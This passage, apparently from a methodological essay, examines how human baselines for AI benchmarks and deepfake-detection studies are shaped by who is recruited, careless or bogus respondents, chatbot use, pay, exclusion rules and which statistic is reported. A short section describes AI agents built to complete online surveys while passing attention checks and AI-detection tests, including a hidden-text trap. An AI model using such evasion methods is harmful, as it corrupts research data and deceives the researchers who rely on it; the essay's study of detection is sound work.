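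An education quota could not have closed the gap either. In the representative sample, the share of people with no more than a high school education was 25 percentage points too low. For that alone to raise the average by 21 points, people with more education would have to outscore this group by about 85 points, for example 90% against 5%. The real difference must have been much smaller, because the population averaged 46% and more than a third of it had stopped at high school. Most of the gap must come from differences between Prolific members and other people with the same level of education.

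Tang and colleagues found such differences when they compared matching groups. Among people with at most a high school education, about 27% of answers to the knowledge questions would have to change for the Prolific results to match Pew's, compared with 13% among graduates. The figure was 28% for people over 50 and 15% for those under 30. Older Prolific members in particular knew more about privacy and used more technology than other Americans their age. Quotas for older or less educated people are therefore filled by the members who are least typical of the groups they represent. Reweighting by age and education has the same problem because it gives those members extra weight.

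Evidence from a wider range of panels is somewhat more favourable to quotas. Stagnaro and colleagues (2026), in *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, surveyed 13,053 people and found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely in both demographics and attitudes, though respondents in those samples often answered less carefully. According to Fabio Giglietto's summary of the paper, the quota samples closest to the population came from Lucid and another commercial panel, Forthright. The study's findings do not necessarily contradict the Prolific result, because the advantage of those samples could come as much from the people the companies recruit as from the quotas. The Prolific comparison held the platform constant, so it is better evidence of the effect of quotas alone.

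Participants' devices could also affect who ends up in a baseline. About 70% of the Lucid and Forthright participants answered on a phone, compared with less than 10% elsewhere, and phone use is a plausible reason for the less careful answers, according to the summary. Phone use cannot explain the low scores that Cohen and colleagues found on commercial panels, because they admitted only people with a desktop or laptop. Many cognitive tests and AI benchmarks have the same requirement because they need a full-sized screen. On panels like Lucid and Forthright, that requirement could exclude most members, including many of the people who made the sample resemble the population.

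## Do online answers measure unaided human effort?

Some online participants click through a test without reading it, and others ask a chatbot for the answers. Both behaviors cause measurement error, which, unlike selection bias, can make a human baseline wrong even when the sample is perfectly representative.

### Careless and bogus answers

Someone who clicks at random on a two-choice test gets about 50%. If attentive participants average 70% and 10% of the sample click at random, the published average is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. This error is fairly small, cutting the margin above chance from 20 points to 18. Three-quarters of the sample would have to click at random to lower the average to 55%. The error is larger on tests where guessing rarely works. With the same 10% answering at random, a 70% average among attentive participants would fall to 65.5% on a four-choice test, and to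 63% if participants had to type their answers.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, used trap questions to find out how common such participants are. In November 2024 he asked 11,114 American adults from Lucid's opt-in marketplace whether they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist, and whether they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. He also asked whether they had visited the International Space Station or served on a Polar-class icebreaker. Eighteen percent of the sample made at least one of these claims. If the same share of people clicked at random on a four-choice test, they would lower a true average of 70% by 8 points. Low effort could therefore plausibly explain much of the 11-point vocabulary gap that Cohen and colleagues found between commercial and crowdsourced panels.

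Mercer uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who make no effort to answer truthfully and just want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Many tend to answer yes rather than click at random. About 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which hardly any honest person would do. On an image test that asks "Is this AI-generated?", someone who always says yes scores 50% if half the images are fake, but 67% if two-thirds are. Careless answers can therefore raise a detection score as well as lower it.

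Bogus answers are also more common in certain groups. People who said they were Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail a trap question than non-Hispanic white participants, and those who said they were under 30 also failed unusually often. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew Research Center, 24% of participants who said they were Hispanic and 12% of those who said they were under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Mercer suspects that many of them lied about their age or ethnicity, perhaps because researchers especially want to recruit these groups.

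This clustering can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that young and old people both spot fake images with 70% accuracy, but 30% of the participants who say they are young click at random and only 5% of the older ones do. The young would score 64% and the old 69%. If the sample had too few young people, reweighting would give the random clickers extra influence.

### Participants who use AI

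Researchers first measured AI use among crowdworkers in June 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell older, human-written summaries from ChatGPT's, and checked its results against records of what the workers had typed and pasted. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries.

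*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from the next month, estimated that around 30% of Prolific workers used AI on a summarising task. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy the text, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these rates may not apply to a short quiz. Showing text as an image is also less effective now that chatbots can read images.

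For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete a survey without a human participant and pass his attention checks and tests for AI. He did not measure how many such agents were taking surveys for money.

Two teams tried to measure this in 2026. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for AI on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that almost all the people passed and many of the agents failed. One hid an instruction in transparent text that people could not see but an agent would read. Another checked for typing that was unnaturally fast or regular. At least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of participants on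 Prolific, 12% on Cint, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on MTurk.

These figures are approximate counts of agents, because a person who pastes in an answer can also fail the tests, and an agent could pass them. One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed every time, though it cost $6.23 per survey to run and would have earned $1.

The other team found far fewer agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint covering 5,200 participants from 10 platforms, reports rates of 11–16% on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool it used, which Westwood says outsiders cannot check. The low figure for Prolific is still believable, because Zhang and colleagues'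 figure of 6% for the platform was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. The two studies disagree more about the other platforms.

Platforms have tightened their checks. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, lists identity verification, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, software that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study. These checks may keep AI agents out, but they do less to stop a verified person from opening a chatbot in another window. Rothschild and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue in *Reply to Westwood* that researchers should treat AI agents and people using chatbots as separate problems.

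For a human baseline, people who consult chatbots are probably the bigger problem. The Prolific-funded preprint found signs that they do so particularly on open-ended or difficult questions, and AI benchmarks consist largely of difficult questions. Such help is also hard to detect on a multiple-choice test, because a participant can photograph the question and click on the chatbot's answer without pasting or typing anything. Where researchers can look for copying, they often find it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) asked participants not to use AI, but its screening stage flagged 38% of those who began the study for selecting and copying the text. Some may have copied it for innocent reasons.

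### When a model is compared partly with models

AI answers can distort an opinion survey. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the suspected AI answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22.

AI answers in a human baseline obscure the difference between people and AI that the baseline is meant to show. Suppose a fifth of the 500 participants in the invented reasoning test submitted answers from the model being tested, which scores 80%. Since the published average is 64%, the other four-fifths must have averaged 60%. The model's true lead is then 20 points instead of 16.

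The same thing happens when people outperform the model. On a puzzle test where people average 90% and the model 40%, if one-fifth of participants used the model, the human baseline would fall to 80%. In both cases the gap shrinks by a fifth, and it would vanish if everyone used the model.

The error can even reverse a result if participants use a better model than the one being tested. Suppose people average 60% unaided and a small new model scores 65%. If a third of the participants use a leading chatbot that scores 90%, the human baseline becomes 70%, and the new model appears worse than people.

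AI use could also make people and models seem to think alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which reports a close match between human and model answers, checked whether bots among the participants could explain the match. It correlated each participant's answers with those of two language models. Bots might have formed a separate cluster with unusually high correlations, but no such cluster appeared. This is evidence against large numbers of bots, but the check could easily miss people who asked a chatbot about a few hard questions.

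Some researchers allow participants to use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let its Prolific participants use the internet or AI tools as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI. Its "human baseline" therefore shows how well people do with optional help from the internet and AI, so it can't support a claim that a model performs better or worse than unaided people.

AI use doesn't always raise participants' scores. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of other participants, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly. The suspected users, almost all of them on MTurk, may have had a chatbot write their text answers and then clicked through the other questions without reading them.

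### What the payment rewards

Most online studies pay a flat fee, which rewards finishing quickly. Suppose a multiple-choice test with four options per question pays $5. It has 12 easy questions that take half a minute each and 8 hard ones that take four minutes each. A participant who can solve every question needs 38 minutes and earns about $8 an hour. If the same person guesses on the hard questions, the test takes about 8 minutes and pays more than $37 an hour, but the expected score drops from 100% to 70%.

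A bonus for correct answers helps only if it is large enough. At 25 cents per correct answer, solving the hard questions instead of guessing would earn this participant an extra $1.50 for half an hour's work. Some bonuses depend on a single result. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) had testers chat with a person and an AI at the same time, and paid both the tester and the person extra if the tester correctly identified which was which. Other studies pay for meeting a minimum standard, which gives participants a good reason to meet it but not to exceed it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, paid $70 to participants whose work passed its quality screens.

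Bonuses for accuracy also make it more profitable to ask a chatbot. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants, will measure both AI use and performance, but it runs until the end of December 2026. Having a human assess the work may also discourage AI use. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants relied on ChatGPT less when a human was going to assess them.

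Time limits make it worthwhile to skip hard questions even when the bonus is generous. With 20 minutes for the invented test, the best plan is to answer the 12 easy questions, solve three hard ones and guess the other five, which gives an expected score of about 81% for someone who could solve everything with more time. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-detection experiment with more than 50,000 participants. They could study the first five images for as long as they liked, but each later image appeared for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or without a limit, chosen at random. The overall accuracy therefore averages quick glances and careful inspection, and probably understates what the same people could do if they took their time.

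### What exclusion rules remove

Researchers usually throw out bad answers, but these are hard to identify. Half of the people who click at random will pass a single yes/no trap question, while only one in 16 will pass four. Mercer found that his four trap questions worked fairly well. He also tried two other methods. One was an automated screening service that checks for inattention, meaningless text and signs of fraud. The other kept only people whose name and address matched a database of registered voters. He reweighted the sample left by each method to resemble American adults, then compared the results.

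| | No exclusions | Trap questions | Automated screening | Voter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average boost to an answer from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Voter matching made the answers worse because it mostly removed honest people who did not want to give their name and address. Trap questions and automated screening improved the answers but made the election estimate less accurate. Trump won by about 2 points, but the genuine participants included too many Harris supporters. The bogus participants had partly offset this by tending to say they had voted for the winner.

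A human baseline can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that everyone in a sample would average 60% unaided on a four-choice test, but 10% click at random and 20% submit AI answers that score 80%. The two errors nearly cancel, and the published average is 60.5%. An attention check that catches all the clickers and none of the AI users would raise it to 64.4%. This risk is realistic because language models easily pass ordinary attention checks.

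Excluding participants also changes who the baseline represents. Automated screening was 13 percentage points more likely to flag people with a high school education or less than to flag college graduates. Some of those flagged may have been genuine participants who wrote poor answers.

An attention check can have the same effect if it tests the skill being measured. Kamali and colleagues showed participants an obviously AI-generated image and excluded anyone who thought it was real. This removes people who weren't looking, but also people who are very bad at spotting fakes. A question about visiting the space station would have caught many careless participants without excluding anyone for being bad at spotting fakes. To study ambiguous cases, Kamali and colleagues also dropped every image that participants had classified with more than 90% accuracy, which removed 14% of all judgements.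 Accuracy on the remaining images was 76% for fakes and 74% for real ones, and putting the easy images back would raise the overall figure by at least 2 points.

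## Whom do the human scores on AI benchmarks describe?

A benchmark's human score depends on which people took the test and which statistic the testers reported, two choices that headlines tend to merge. The statistic might be an average, a median, a best score or the share of tasks that at least one person solved. The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much each choice matters, because several kinds of people have taken closely related versions of them.

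François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and keeps some tasks hidden so that developers cannot train models on them.

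### Two testers and 946 crowdworkers

Two people tried the original hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. Between them they solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They were probably not typical, since *ARC-AGI-2* attributes scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger group of 1,729 MTurk workers, who each received $10 and a chance of a $1 bonus. Of these, 783 worked on the easier training tasks and 946 on the public evaluation tasks. Each person was assigned usually five tasks, and about ten people tried each task. The evaluation group averaged 64.2%, more than 30 points below the two testers.

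The workers' 64.2% average is based on three attempts per task. Models usually get two, and after two attempts the workers averaged 60.2%. The workers also did public tasks, which people have generally found easier than the hidden tasks the two testers did. The gap between the two groups would probably have been wider if they had done the same tasks.

Dropouts make the workers' average less certain. About 26% of the evaluation group quit before finishing, compared with 11% of the group with easier tasks, which suggests that difficulty drove some people away. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would be 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Neither extreme is realistic, but the true figure for everyone who started is probably somewhat below 64.2%.

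The workers also differed greatly in how well they did. About 34% solved every evaluation task they tried, and 17% solved none. If every worker had the same 64% chance of solving each of five tasks, about 11% would have solved all five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Dropouts who tried only one or two tasks account for some of this gap, but most of it probably reflects real differences in skill or effort. By Meng's identity, the average score is especially sensitive to who takes part when scores vary this much.

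On ARC-AGI-1, the choice of participants also changes the date at which AI reached "human level" by about a year and a half. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on hidden tasks, or 88% with far more computing power. It had passed the average MTurk worker, but neither of the two testers. Claude Fable 5 had passed both testers by June 2026, when it scored 98.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Results*.

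The choice of statistic matters as much. Of the evaluation tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one MTurk worker, so the same 946 people can support a human score of 48% (the average on the first attempt), 60%, 64% or 99%. LeGris and colleagues regard the highest figure as a measure of competence, or what people can solve in principle. They expect it to be more robust than the average, which they say reflects how "a paid Internet worker" performs at a particular rate of pay.

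That is a reasonable use of the 98.8%, but no individual achieved it. It is the share of tasks solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each task separately. The equivalent for AI would be the share of tasks that at least one of ten systems solved. When LeGris and colleagues compared the workers with a system built on GPT-4o, they found 225 tasks that only people solved and two that only the system solved. This comparison set about ten people per task against a single system. With two attempts each, people averaged 60% and the system scored 42%, a lead of 18 points for people. The lead grows to 56 points when people get credit for every task that any one of them solved.

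### What a human score of 100% means

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation invited more than 400 members of the public to test sessions in San Diego. It paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. The foundation's leaderboard listed the human panel at 100%, meaning that each task had been solved by at least two people. Participants attempted an average of 26 test grids per session, far fewer than the 120 tasks in each hidden set, so the 100% is the panel's combined result and not a typical participant's score.

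Several averages for ARC-AGI-2 are also in circulation:

| Human score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75% | Attempts on the selected tasks, apparently including the easier public training tasks |
| 66% | Attempts on individual test grids, apparently from the selected tasks |
| 62% | Attempts on all candidate test grids, including those later rejected |
| 60% | The "human panel" average on the foundation's website, with no stated set of tasks |
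| 53% or lower | An estimate for the semi-private set, the hidden tasks used to score commercial models |

The first three come from *ARC-AGI-2*, and eWeek reported the 60% when the benchmark launched. The 75% is probably too high for the semi-private set, because the foundation moved tasks that most people found easy into the training set.

The estimate of 53% or lower comes from a histogram in *ARC-AGI-2* of how many people solved each task. In the semi-private set, about 4.8 people solved each task on average. The ARC Prize Foundation has said that 9 or 10 people attempted each task on average. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, and by 10 gives 48%.

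This argument is weakest on the number of attempts. *ARC-AGI-2* reports 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%. The two counts may differ because the paper excludes anyone who looked at a task for five seconds or less, which would leave out people who quickly skipped a hard puzzle. The average on the semi-private set was therefore probably between a half and two-thirds.

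The best models now score far above that range. The foundation lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. But all three appear to fall slightly short of people when compared with a human score of 100%.

### How hard tasks pass the filter

A task could enter ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. This rule removes impossible tasks, but many very hard ones can pass by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, and nine randomly chosen people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of them will solve it.

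- The chance that nobody solves it is (8/9)⁹, or about 35%.
- The chance that exactly one person solves it is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 39%.
- The chance that two or more people solve it is what remains, about 26%.

So about a quarter of such tasks would pass, and the claim that at least two people solved each one would be true, even though eight in nine people cannot solve it.

The filter also makes the selected tasks look easier than they are. Tasks of this kind that pass will have averaged 2.3 solvers out of nine, a recorded success rate of about 26%, more than double the true 11%. Giving the selected tasks to a new group of people avoids this error.

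The effect is smaller for easier tasks. A task that half of people can solve would pass the filter 98% of the time, and its recorded success rate would be almost right. How much the filter inflated ARC-AGI-2's averages therefore depends on how many of the candidate tasks were very hard.

### The median player who never finished

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports testing 458 paid participants in San Francisco, while the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 486. The foundation did not tell participants that the tests had anything to do with AI, so AI enthusiasts had no special reason to sign up. It calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans" because at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it.

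The foundation has published the results for the 25 public games. Participants played them 342 times and finished 145 times, a success rate of 42%. One game accounts for 54 of those plays, and without it the rate is 45%. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. Only six of the 25 games had a success rate above 50%. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the success rate on them was probably lower.

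The incentives may have lowered these rates. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, so someone who was stuck could often earn more by moving on. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes before the testers prompted them to stop. But the testers also excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the success rates.

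ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline, not on the share of games it finishes. For each level, the foundation divides the baseline number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves. In April the foundation switched to the median player's, so that one unusually lucky run could not set the baseline.

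The choice of which player to compare a model against can make a large difference to its score. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 36, 45 and 60 moves, and a model needs 36. The model scores (24/36)², or 44%, against the second-best player and 100% against the median player.

The foundation reported that the new rules raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that the "median player" is the median of only those who finished the level. If only two or three people finish, the rule still picks the second-best player. This happened on the final level of five of the 25 public games, and final levels count most towards the score. In 15 of the games, most players never finished, so a median over everyone who played would give no move count for the final level.

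The baseline is therefore stronger than its name suggests. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states in its summary that the model used fewer moves than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. The model actually beat the median successful player, which is a more impressive result. Someone who gets stuck on the last of six levels can score at most 71%, however efficient they were on the first five, so the average participant must also have scored well below 100%.

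The foundation now lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 needed a special test setup for its score. This setup lets a model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, while in the standard setup it keeps only the notes it writes down. The earlier GPT-6 scored 99.9% with the special setup and 62.7% with the standard one. The special setup is arguably the fairer comparison, because people remember their own reasoning between moves.

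### Who was sampled, and which number was reported

The table lists the human results for the whole ARC-AGI series. The last column shows the share of tasks that at least one person solved for ARC-AGI-1, or that at least two people solved for the later versions.

| Test | Participants | Average success rate | Solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, hidden tasks | Two testers | 97.5% | 100% |
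| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 946 MTurk workers, two attempts | 60% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | People in San Diego | 48–66% (estimated) | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | People in San Francisco | 42% | 100% |

The averages range from 42% to 97.5% because both the difficulty of the tasks and the participants vary. The share of tasks solved by someone, in the last column, barely changes. For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 it had to be 100%, because the testers rejected or revised every task that fewer than two people solved. ARC-AGI-1 had no such rule, but ten ordinary crowdworkers per task produced almost the same figure as two exceptional testers. Selection bias therefore hardly affects this share, and for the same reason it is almost useless for estimating how well a typical person would do.

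Headlines often describe one group of people when the score comes from another. The Decoder presented ARC-AGI-3 as offering a $2 million prize for any AI that "matches untrained humans". The participants were untrained, but at that time a score of 100% meant matching the second-best of about ten of them. A model that matched the typical participant would have scored much less than 100%.

*ARC-AGI-2* offers a reason to think that the choice of participants matters little. The testers asked participants about their occupation, technical experience, mathematical background and puzzle-solving ability, and none of the answers was clearly related to performance. If such traits do not affect scores, a sample with too many programmers should still give the right average.

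This evidence is useful, but it comes only from people who agreed to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles in a conference room. The selection bias depends on how they differ from people who would never have agreed, which this evidence cannot show. People's descriptions of their own puzzle-solving ability may also be too inaccurate to predict much. The Danish conscripts are a reason for caution, because those who came back for a retest had scored higher in their youth than those who did not.

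### Baselines of three, 12 and 24 people

Hundreds of people took the ARC-AGI tests, but many benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 have human baselines from a few dozen people or fewer. These scores are often presented as describing "humans", although none of the three benchmarks below used anything like the representative sample that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on skills such as counting letters and repairing altered characters in English, Chinese and Korean. The human baseline came from three native speakers of each language, who averaged 89.2%. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 65.6%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models fall well short of "human-level performance".

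They also found that a sample of 200 questions per type of task gave nearly the same results as the full set. But a claim about native speakers also depends on the number of people tested. Extra questions measure the same three speakers more precisely without adding any information about other speakers. If speakers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three chosen at random has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. The lead over o3 is nearly 24 points, so chance in who was selected is unlikely to explain it.

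*AwarenessBench* has more participants but a much weaker claim to have compared models with people in general. It tests language models on skills such as judging their own knowledge and understanding other people's beliefs. Its human baseline comes from three groups of 12, who answered a subset of 153 questions:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best of 18 models | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
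| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

The paper reports that the best model "surpasses human averages overall". The model leads the high-school students by 4.1 points but the engineers by only 0.1. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 12 randomly chosen engineers would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the model and the engineers are effectively tied. All three groups were still in education or had stayed in it for a long time, and none included an adult who had left school at 16 or anyone who had retired.

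The paper also compares the best of 18 models with the average person in each group. Using the median model instead would change the result, because it scored below all three groups' averages. The 12 engineers averaged 66.7, so the best of them almost certainly beat the best model, unless they all had nearly identical scores.

In Jin, Wang and colleagues' *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, two to five people from a group of 24 answered each of the 640 questions. The average person would therefore have answered between 53 and 133 questions, and the people answering varied from question to question. If only two people answered a question, one person's mistake would halve its human score.

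Jin and colleagues write in their abstract that six models "exceed human performance in general", which put people seventh in a ranking with 26 models. When neighbouring scores are close, replacing a few of the 24 participants could move people up or down several places. The study also found that people were better than the models at auditory processing, which includes telling similar sounds apart. That result is easier to believe because it does not depend on people's exact rank, though it could also change with other participants if these 24 had unusually good hearing or musical training.

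A small panel can still be useful. Three people are enough to show that a task is possible, and a lead of 24 points can be too large for sampling error to explain. But sampling error could easily explain a lead of 0.1 points over 12 engineers.

### Expert baselines

Researchers who claim that AI matches experts have to choose which experts to test, even if they don't need to represent the whole public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take these people about two hours.

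Many of the human times in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) come from professionals whom Kwa, West and colleagues at METR paid to do the tasks. These "baseliners" worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended highly ranked universities. They were well qualified for the work, but METR found many of them through its employees' professional networks, which made them a convenience sample of experts. Programmers who knew nobody at METR, or who earned too much for the fee to interest them, were less likely to take part.

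METR calculated the length of a task from successful attempts only. If one baseliner finishes in two hours and another gives up after eight, the task counts as a two-hour task. This is sensible, because nobody knows how long the second person would have needed, but it makes the task seem shorter than it would be for the average baseliner. ARC-AGI-3's median has the same limitation.

The choice of experts can matter even more. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to resolve the same issues. Both groups were expert programmers, but the maintainers already knew the code. A five-hour time horizon measured with contractors on tasks like these would therefore fall to between 17 minutes and an hour if maintainers supplied the baseline.

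This error matters less for METR's best-known finding, that time horizons have grown exponentially. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the rate of growth stays the same. The error matters when someone concludes from a single horizon that a model can do five hours of an employee's work, because the employee may know the code far better than the people METR timed.

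## Do different groups of participants score differently on the same detection test?

The effect of recruitment is easiest to see when two groups take the same test, but few studies of AI detection allow that comparison. In two that do, one group did better than guessing and the other did worse.

### Paid recruits and website visitors

The largest comparison comes from Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024). In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, they tested whether people can tell real political speeches from deepfakes, which are recordings altered by AI to show something that never happened. The test used 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them real. For the fakes, voice actors read invented scripts and a lip-syncing program altered genuine footage to match. Each speech appeared in one of seven randomly chosen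 formats, ranging from a transcript alone to a video with sound and subtitles. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake, and the website told them the right answer after each judgement.

The team gave this test to 501 Americans recruited through Prolific, who earned $9.78 an hour, with a $5 bonus for the most accurate 1%. It also made the test available on a public website, where 41,313 unpaid visitors who had found the site through search engines or the news passed an attention check.

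| Form of the speech | Prolific recruits | Website visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64% without subtitles, 69% with | 65% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound and subtitles | 85% | 82% |
| Video with sound, no subtitles | 86% | 83% |

Both groups did worst on transcripts and best on video with sound, so either group's scores would have supported the claim that fakes are easier to spot in video than in text. But the gap between the groups ranged from 14 points on transcripts to one or two on silent video. On transcripts, a researcher with only the recruits' scores would conclude that people do slightly better than chance at telling from the words alone whether a politician said them, while one with only the visitors' scores would conclude that they do worse than chance.

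The recruits made roughly 2,300 judgements of transcripts and the visitors many more, so chance can't explain the 14-point gap. Practice is a more plausible explanation, because nearly all the recruits judged all 32 speeches, while the average visitor judged about ten and so had less feedback to learn from.

The recruits' accuracy rose by only 0.12 points with each speech, however. Their judgements came, on average, between the 16th and 17th speech. The visitors' came earlier on average, but the 15% of visitors who finished the test supplied nearly half of the visitors' judgements. Allowing for that, the recruits' extra practice probably added a little under one point to their accuracy. It would have added less than two points even if every visitor had stopped after one speech. People may learn fastest from their first few answers, in which case these figures are somewhat too low, but practice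 would still explain little of the gap on transcripts or audio.

Where the visitors lived probably matters more. About 76% were outside the United States, so many probably knew less about what Biden and Trump tend to say and how they sound. That would lower their scores most on transcripts and audio and least on silent video, where the main clue is how the mouth moves, and the gaps between the groups follow this pattern.

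Unfamiliarity can't easily explain a score as low as 43%, though, because someone who knew nothing about either politician should get about 50%. The scoring may have played a part. Participants answered by moving a slider that had 50% confidence at its centre. If visitors left it there for 14% of the transcripts and guessed on the rest, and the analysis counted the centred answers as wrong, they would score 43%. This is only a guess, and the same habit should also have lowered the visitors' scores on silent videos, which it apparently did not.

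Pay could also have contributed to the gap, since the Prolific members had promised to concentrate for 15 minutes and could win a bonus. About 43% of the people who started the test on the public website failed the attention check, compared with 8% of the Prolific members. The researchers excluded everyone who failed, so the published gap is between the more attentive members of each group. Including those who failed would probably have widened it.

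The participants recruited through Prolific and the visitors who found the test online also differed in country, pay and persistence. Together, these differences can move a score by up to 14 points, but the comparison can't show how much of that is selection bias and how much is measurement error from visitors who weren't trying.

### When the visitors did better

Volunteers sometimes score higher than paid participants. In the news quizzes that Pew ran in 2013, website visitors scored well above a random sample of adults. Visitors also seem to have done better in the deepfake experiment that Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*.

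That project had 15,016 participants in two online studies. In the second, 304 people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 videos, one at a time, and could change each answer after seeing a detection program's conclusion. More than 9,000 people who found the website on their own judged videos from the same collection. The recruits averaged 66%, according to Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. According to an article in Nautilus, average accuracy, weighted by confidence, was between 66% and 72% depending on the participants. The recruits were therefore at the bottom of the range, and at least some of the visitors scored up to 6 points higher.

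The people in these videos were unknown actors, and participants judged whether a program had altered the actors' faces, so knowing American politics would not have helped. This fits the idea that foreign visitors were at a particular disadvantage with the speeches, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. The gap between groups on one test can't be used to correct a score on the other, because it would move the score in the wrong direction.

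Bray and colleagues disregarded the visitors' results. The visitors had no financial reason to do well, they could stop after a single video, and apparently nothing prevented them from taking the test again. They judged fewer than seven videos each on average, and only 10% judged 17 or more. These are good reasons to distrust the visitors' average, but they don't make the recruits' average representative. Nautilus calls the 304 recruits "nationally representative", which for a Prolific sample can mean only that it matched the population on a few traits.

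Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024), in *Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers*, found no relationship between skill at recognising faces and skill at spotting altered ones. They gave the same two tests to Berlin police officers and to "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Across both groups, 193 people took a test that asked which of two videos was fake, and 132 took one that showed a single video at a time. The researchers also compared the super-recognisers with the participants in the original experiment.

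A baseline with too many super-recognisers might therefore still be accurate. But only 68 super-recognisers took the single-video test, and the researchers set a strict threshold for statistical significance, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

### Students and Prolific members in a Turing test

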